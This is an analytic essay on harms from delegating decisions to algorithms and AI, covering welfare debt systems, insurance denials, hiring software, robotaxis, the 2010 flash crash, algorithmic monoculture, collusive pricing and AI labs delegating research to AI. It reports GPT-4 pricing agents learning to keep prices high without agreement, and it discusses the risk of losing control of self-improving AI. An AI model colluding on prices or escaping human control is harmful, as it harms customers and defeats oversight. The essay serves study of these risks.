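Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services designed it, and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

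The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the system spread them evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. People in this position had to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from years before.

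*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, about A$2,000 each, often through private debt collectors. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

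The public knew about the problem early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates heavy criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Administrative tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in that time, but each decision canceled one person's debt and bound nobody else, so the department could keep losing cases and sending notices. The scheme stopped only after the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in a 2019 test case. The royal commission came later, after the opposition had promised one and won an election. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

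RNZ (2025) puts the state's total cost for repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, more than all the debts the scheme raised. Only about A$587 million of that is compensation. The first settlement provided A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The victims' law firm expects to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, by which time some people will have waited about twelve years.

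If we treat the Australian state as the delegator, it eventually bore a large share of the harm. But taxpayers provided the money, and the ministers and officials who approved the scheme in 2015 did not have to repay any of it. Shareholders face a similar problem when a manager leaves before a loss appears, except that they can sell their shares and taxpayers have no equivalent option.

The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them wrongly. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff then examined the high-scoring applications. Under a harsh reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. Debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and some parents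 lost their homes.

In the Dutch case, the model selected people for scrutiny and officials handled everything after that, which is closer to advice than to delegation. The authority had been treating parents this way for years before it had the model, and removing the software would not have fixed the flaws in the law.

The national ombudsman criticized the tax authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court kept upholding its strict approach until October 2019. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, working with two persistent members of parliament, turned the affair into a national scandal. A parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the March election and stayed in office. The data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the fine was paid with public money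 and stayed within the state.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further in removing people from the decision. From October 2013, its new system, MiDAS, looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's. It sent suspected claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the file. Claimants could be fined up to four times the benefit as well as repaying it, so a person wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state collected by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

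The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. It stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, about four months after claimants sued in federal court. Michigan refunded about $21 million, but victims had to go to the state's supreme court to establish that they could claim damages. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

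Correction can be faster. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. The records often missed the journey home, and many of the families had only been on vacation. The mistake came from matching data, not from an AI system's judgment. Journalists at The Detail and *The Guardian* reported it that autumn, and within weeks the authority apologized and promised to check payroll records before stopping payments. It helped that families notice a missing payment immediately and can easily show that they still live in Britain.

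### Patients who could appeal but mostly didn't

Insurers can also gain from their own errors. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance that covers older Americans. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care. Members are customers and can change plans at certain times of year. But someone leaving the hospital after a stroke needs a nursing facility that week, so they are in much the same position as the bakery that lost its overdraft.

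naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, makes an algorithm called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after the hospital. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out what they and later plaintiffs allege: that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, that staff who departed from it risked dismissal, and that patients who won an appeal promptly received another denial. Some plaintiffs say they paid up to $70,000 for their own care, as the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reported, and others say that patients who went without care deteriorated or died.

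UnitedHealth disputes this and in court denied any use of nH Predict. Its subsidiary Optum says that the algorithm is a care-support tool and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

Government data show that something was wrong with the denials, whether people or software made them. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of them, for UnitedHealth and other insurers. It denied 14%, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that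 patients appealed.

Across all 19 insurers, patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of denials but won 95% of those appeals. So out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed, one was upheld on appeal, and 82 were never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95% rate may not apply to those 82. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, insurers kept the savings from about 20 wrongful denials, more than the 17 they had to reverse.

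The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained UnitedHealth's internal records for its report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In 2021 a committee tentatively approved one automated model after hearing that it sped up reviews and increased denials. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, which would be an improvement if true. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. A company that could predict this well could refuse care mainly to people who wouldn't appeal, though the records do not show that UnitedHealth did so.

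The investigators said the figures are troubling whether software or people made the decisions. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company was changing several things at once.

Publicity had little visible effect. The news site STAT exposed the use of nH Predict in March 2023, and the lawsuit followed that November. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out in a letter to UnitedHealth that its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.9% in June 2024, slightly above the 12.6% of 2022. The company had reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed. Hospitals have more leverage than patients. In a survey of health systems, 19% said they had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023. Dropping a plan puts market pressure on the insurer, but it also leaves the plan's members with fewer places to go.

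Seven years after nH Predict came into use, the two sides in the lawsuit are still exchanging evidence. Two of the seven claims survive, both resting on UnitedHealth's written promise that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of records, including its savings projections. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add a filed-rate defense, which is the argument that courts may not award damages that would in effect alter prices approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs had argued that this change came more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

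### Job applicants and the software they didn't choose

Job applicants have even less influence over the companies that make screening software, because employers choose and pay for it. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its products. An applicant can try another employer, but that employer may use the same software.

Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*). He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate by age, race and disability. Workday says the claims are false (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

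The court has so far let the case against the vendor, Workday, proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this was low. In June 2026 the judge also let the claims under California law continue, as Hoff reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026).

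More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments from the filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. These arguments show how hard it is to trace such harm. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

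Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating a rejection as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because most applications fail anyway. If a biased tool raised older applicants' rejection rate from 95% to 97%, their chance of getting through would fall by two-fifths, yet almost all of them would report rejection or silence with or without the tool. Only data on applicants' ages and outcomes could settle the question, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

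If the allegations are true, employers lose good candidates too, but they don't see how the careers of the people they rejected turn out, so competition can do little to correct the errors. Nobody has shown how many people the software harmed, if any, and after more than three years the case has not reached the question of whether the software discriminated.

### How Cruise lost its permit

A robotaxi can also injure someone who never agreed to use it, but the injury is much harder to overlook than a rejected application. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and pedestrians, other drivers and emergency crews had to deal with their mistakes.

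By mid-2023 Cruise cars had driven through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. A firefighter had to break one car's window to get it out of the way. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, describes these incidents and argues that companies should not police themselves. Protesters disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. City officials objected too, but the state controlled the permits, and in August 2023 it approved paid driverless service around the clock.

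Days later, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* argued that such failures get unusual attention because everyone can see them, whereas nobody notices the drunk-driving crashes that don't happen. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, so visibility had so far slowed the company but not stopped it.

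On October 2, 2023, a driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the incident by not disclosing the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to show officials the full video from the car's cameras over a poor internet connection, then failed to mention what it showed. The suspension was therefore a penalty for concealment as well as for the injury, with the car's video as proof.

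Cruise paid about $2.1 million in state and federal fines and settled with the woman for $8 million to $12 million, according to news reports. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. If these payments had been the only consequence, Cruise could have treated them as a cost of expansion.

Losing the permit was far worse for Cruise. It stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. One investor, General Motors, then reduced its spending and in December 2024 stopped funding the robotaxis, citing the time and money they still needed and the growing competition. That explanation is believable, since Cruise had been losing billions before the accident, and General Motors might have given up anyway. But Waymo had San Francisco's driverless taxi business to itself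 while Cruise was off the road. The public's part is harder to measure. Residents and fire crews made the failures a political issue, but there is no sign that passengers stopped using Cruise before the state took away its permit.

The case shows that an official can make harm to outsiders very expensive for a delegator. Unlike compensation, the value of a permit doesn't depend on the size of any one injury. The payments company in the earlier example would race its rival unless it faced more than 110% of the harm it caused, and the threat of losing a license can easily exceed that. Revoking a permit can also be excessive. If a company's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road may cause more injuries than it prevents.

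Waymo's record makes that a serious objection. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data. Investors have rewarded the company, which raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026.

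In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to the federal road safety agency the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and the company kept operating.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a closer test of whether a careful market leader will protect outsiders on its own. In Austin, its cars repeatedly drove past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Passengers had no reason to complain, since the illegal passes shortened their trips. The school district used cameras on its buses to count at least 19 violations in the fall of 2025, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. In December, after federal investigators had begun asking questions, Waymo recalled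 the software in more than 3,000 cars.

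## How can delegation harm a whole market when each firm's choice looks sound?

Austin's school district could count how often Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses because each incident involved a particular car and bus. Market-wide harm, by contrast, comes from many firms at once, so a firm that reviews its own decision may find nothing wrong with it.

Delegation can harm a whole market through errors or through systems that do exactly what their owners want. If trading programs crash a market, more reliable programs would help. But if pricing programs raise everyone's rent, waiting for a better model is no remedy, because a more capable one may raise rents further. Harm from systems that work as intended is not premature delegation in the strict sense, which depends on how reliable the system is. Competition can still fail to correct either kind of harm, because the firms responsible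 don't bear it.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. That October, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

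Bad news about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30, the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It left the sale to an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

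The rule makes sense if a busier market can absorb more selling, but not when traders are only passing the same contracts around. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency trading firms, which hold contracts very briefly, double that volume by reselling to each other, the algorithm sells 1,800 instead, even though no one has arrived who will hold the contracts for longer.

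Something like this happened on May 6. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and built up a position of about 3,300, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down share prices too.

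In 14 seconds after 2:45, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Trading in individual shares broke down next. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. One firm can pause without much harm, but this time many paused or withdrew together. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a cent, which dealers had posted to satisfy a rule, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at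 prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

Most of the decisions behind the crash were defensible. An automatic pause is a sensible precaution, and one would have helped Knight Capital two years later. The seller was widely reported to be the fund manager Waddell & Reed. In its defense, the firm said its trades were about 1% of the day's volume, which the market would normally absorb easily (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

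The fund's choice still deserves some criticism. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On May 6 it sold that many in 20 minutes. The report may also have missed a culprit. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao in 2015 with offenses that included placing thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel, just before the crash. But some share prices would not have fallen to a cent without the automatic reactions of many other firms.

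The exchanges canceled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, so an investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $20 did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that investors who sold at depressed prices could still have lost substantially. The fund presumably got poor prices too, but its own loss did not depend on how much they lost. The overall damage was smaller than the most extreme prices suggest, since more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

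The main corrections came from exchanges and regulators rather than from the firms' losses. The SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. No trading firm could have done this alone, because a firm that pauses while others keep trading only removes one more buyer.

### AI traders and faster bank runs

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Central banks now worry that AI systems could set off similar chain reactions, partly because many firms may rely on similar systems. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised concerns about traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data. The same month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents that respond to similar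 information or interact across institutions could make prices more volatile and cash harder to raise, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Barr also warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs. Suppose a bank has $5 billion in deposits and can raise $500 million in a day. A rumor leads customers to move 12% of the deposits, or $600 million, elsewhere. The bank can borrow or sell assets to pay them if the withdrawals take a week, but it can't raise enough if their AI agents move the money in an hour. Each depositor whose agent got the money out in time will think delegating was a good idea, while the harm falls on slower customers, the bank's borrowers and perhaps the deposit insurer.

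Reliance on a small group of AI providers can expose financial institutions to the same problems even when they use AI for different tasks. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes this point to a European Central Bank article, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). For example, one faulty update could disrupt one bank's fraud checks and another's credit scoring on the same morning.

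The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, warned in 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, as quoted in Investment Executive. In October 2025 it added that dependence on the same models and specialized hardware could lead to herd-like behavior, according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) says that report is mainly about how authorities can monitor AI adoption and reliance on a few suppliers.

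These warnings describe what could happen and don't measure how alike AI traders already are. Few British financial firms give their AI agents much autonomy yet, so a crash in Britain caused mainly by such agents may not happen soon.

The FSB has also drawn up 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that they cover each institution's governance and its management of AI from development to use. The FSB has since finalized them. They may well prevent another failure like Knight's, but they would do less to prevent a repeat of May 2010, when many firms each followed reasonable procedures that caused trouble in combination.

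### When rivals use the same algorithm

Shared AI systems can make a market worse off even under ordinary conditions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that can choose between their own recruiters and an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately but gives every firm the same ranking.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's recruiters recognize the outstanding applicant 50% of the time, and the two teams err independently. The algorithm recognizes the applicant 70% of the time, but when it misses, it misses for both firms. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

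| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, down from 37.5% when both used recruiters. With recruiters, the first team missed the applicant half the time, but the second team then still had a 50% chance of noticing, so one of the firms hired the applicant 75% of the time. With a shared algorithm, both firms miss the applicant together, so one of them hires the applicant only 70% of the time.

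A firm that notices its hiring has slipped can't fix it alone, because going back to recruiters would cut its chance to 32.5%.

The first firm to adopt the algorithm improves the market. The chance that either firm hires the outstanding applicant rises from 75% to 85%, because the two firms now make different mistakes. When the second firm adopts it too, that firm gains 2.5 percentage points and the first firm loses 17.5. Delegating to the same software, at the same accuracy, can therefore be sound for the first firm and premature for the second.

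In this example, both firms end up worse off only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, the second firm would keep its recruiters. Above it, both firms do better with the algorithm than they did with recruiters, although it would still be best for the market if one firm used the algorithm and the other used recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in one standard model of ranking errors, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result. The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In another example the loss is about 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that small, steady losses would be hard to notice because there is no sudden failure. Under some other assumptions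 about errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm or even helps.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved a limit on the damage. When firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. The paper describes this as reassuring, although half would be a terrible result in practice. The proof assumes that no hire does a firm more harm than good, and that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. An algorithm biased against a group of applicants can break the second assumption, and if the bias is bad enough, the limit disappears. The calculation also counts only the value of hires to firms, so it leaves out the harm to a good applicant whom every employer rejects.

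Firms that buy AI models from different vendors may find that the models make the same mistakes more often than they expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Test questions are simpler than business decisions, but Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models screened résumés. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

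### Prices that no one agreed to raise

Competitors who agree to keep prices high usually break the law. Pricing algorithms can reach high prices without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by simulating a market with two sellers, each of which let a simple learning program set its price. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually came to favor those that had earned the most, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

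For a product that cost $1 to make, full competition would have produced a price of about $1.47 and a monopoly about $1.92. The programs' prices settled between the two, capturing about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other responded by cutting its own, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. This retaliation usually made undercutting unprofitable. The effect was weaker with more sellers, and four programs captured 56% of the extra profit.

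These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far too many for most real businesses. Language models don't need so many. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices, with instructions in ordinary English to pursue long-run profit. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference, and prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor would sell more. A manager could therefore raise prices across a market by giving an agent an instruction that looks harmless.

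Both experiments used simulated markets, mostly with two sellers running the same software, which makes coordination easier. But Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among real petrol stations in Germany that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with only two competing stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both adopted it, but didn't change when only one did.

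The firms profit from this harm and their customers pay for it, so each firm's share of the harm is negative, as it was for the welfare agencies that billed people for debts they didn't owe. Markets correct themselves through losses, but here the firm that loses money is the one that cuts its price and starts a price war. The systems are working as intended, so better ones could increase the harm. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could collude too.

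The best-known legal dispute about pricing software concerns RealPage, an American company that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them align their rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations. Unlike the programs in the experiments, which saw only each other's prices, RealPage had access to competing landlords' private data, and this gave prosecutors a specific practice to challenge.

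In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through such software cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for each apartment the software priced. That estimate depends on separating the effect of coordination from the effect of the software's demand forecasts, which could also raise rents.

In a settlement proposed with the Department of Justice in November 2025, RealPage agreed that its software would stop using other landlords' private data to recommend rents, and would train on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by renters, Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, which is under 4% of the White House estimate for a single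 year. The data restrictions probably matter more than the money, but they would not stop independent programs from learning to keep prices high, as they did in the experiments.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the savings, but other firms share the loss when those workers spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will therefore automate more than is good for the firms themselves.

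Suppose ten equal firms make up an industry. A worker earns $50,000, and AI can do the same job for $15,000, so each layoff saves the firm $35,000 a year. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves the worker's income $35,000 lower. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by $17,500. The firm that laid off the worker loses only a tenth of that, $1,750, and its competitors lose the other $15,750.

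Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $50,000 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until that cost reaches $33,250, which is its saving per job minus its own lost sales, and so it replaces 66.5% of its workers. If the ten firms could decide together, they would count the sales lost by all ten, stop at $17,500 and replace 35%. With a very large number of firms, each would automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

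The trap would be worse if AI cost $35,000 a job, because no layoff would then benefit the firms as a group. Each layoff would save a firm $15,000 but cost the industry $17,500 in sales. Each firm would still gain by automating at least its easiest jobs, because it would lose only $1,750 of its own sales per layoff.

A monopolist in this model makes the right choice for itself because it bears all the lost sales, but adding competitors makes excessive automation worse. So does making AI more productive, because each firm then automates to take business from the others, and these gains cancel out when every firm does it. This excessive automation isn't premature delegation, because the AI system does the job well and no level of reliability would solve the problem.

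Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. In the first example, the tax would be $15,750 per job, the amount each layoff costs competitors. A universal basic income would help the people laid off but would not change what a firm gains or loses from one more layoff.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much owners and laid-off workers spend on the industry's products. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on them. If owners spent at least half of the savings this way, the shortfall in the first example would disappear. The result reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, because each firm then ignores the extra spending it creates for others and automates too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting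 drops in income. They accept that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale their argument requires, and present the problem as a weakness in the economy that could become serious.

The basic model also overstates the waste. Its firms make as many goods after the layoffs as before but sell them for less, so buyers save part of the revenue the firms lose.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. They also find that each firm ignores the sales other firms lose when it automates, and that this can cause a slump with high unemployment. But in their model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by keeping the economy at full employment. Firms then invest in the new technology, and workers eventually consume more because higher output makes up for their smaller share of it.

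That policy has limits. Automation reduces demand for labor, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so real wages fall through inflation instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which a central bank can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or labor tax cuts, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

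Such subsidies may also be easier to run than an automation tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) favors some taxes on AI but cites skeptics who think automation taxes would be hard to define and administer. A tax office can see how many people a firm employs, but it would have to guess how many the firm would have employed without AI, especially if the firm never hired them.

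## Who bears the risk when AI developers delegate AI research to AI?

The harm from automating jobs would build up slowly, and governments could repair some of it. AI developers may be taking a much larger risk by handing AI research itself to AI systems. These systems help build more capable successors, which can then take over more of the research, a process developers call recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of its own progress, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

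If people lost control of such a system, most of the victims would never have dealt with the laboratory that built it. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is, but the harm to outsiders could be larger than from any other delegation, up to human extinction. This is therefore the hardest case for the claim that self-interest will restrain those who delegate.

### What the laboratories hand over

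When OpenAI staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

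Agents do an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. Nobody can approve every step of that much work, so much of it is delegated. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In the six months before OpenAI's September account, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the agents' role may be growing. Researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

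Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

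That speed is the main gain from delegating early. If AI accounted for all of the acceleration, a laboratory that refused to delegate for a year would finish almost 11 months of progress behind a rival that started level. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes how such a lead can grow, because a better internal model helps to build the next one faster. Early products also attract users, who provide data that improve the model and then find it inconvenient to switch.

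### Why half-reliable systems are tempting

Nobody wants to delegate to a system that usually fails. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that begins when a system becomes useful. Such a system does many things well, so the incentive to deploy it is huge, but it still makes mistakes and nobody understands it well enough to trust it.

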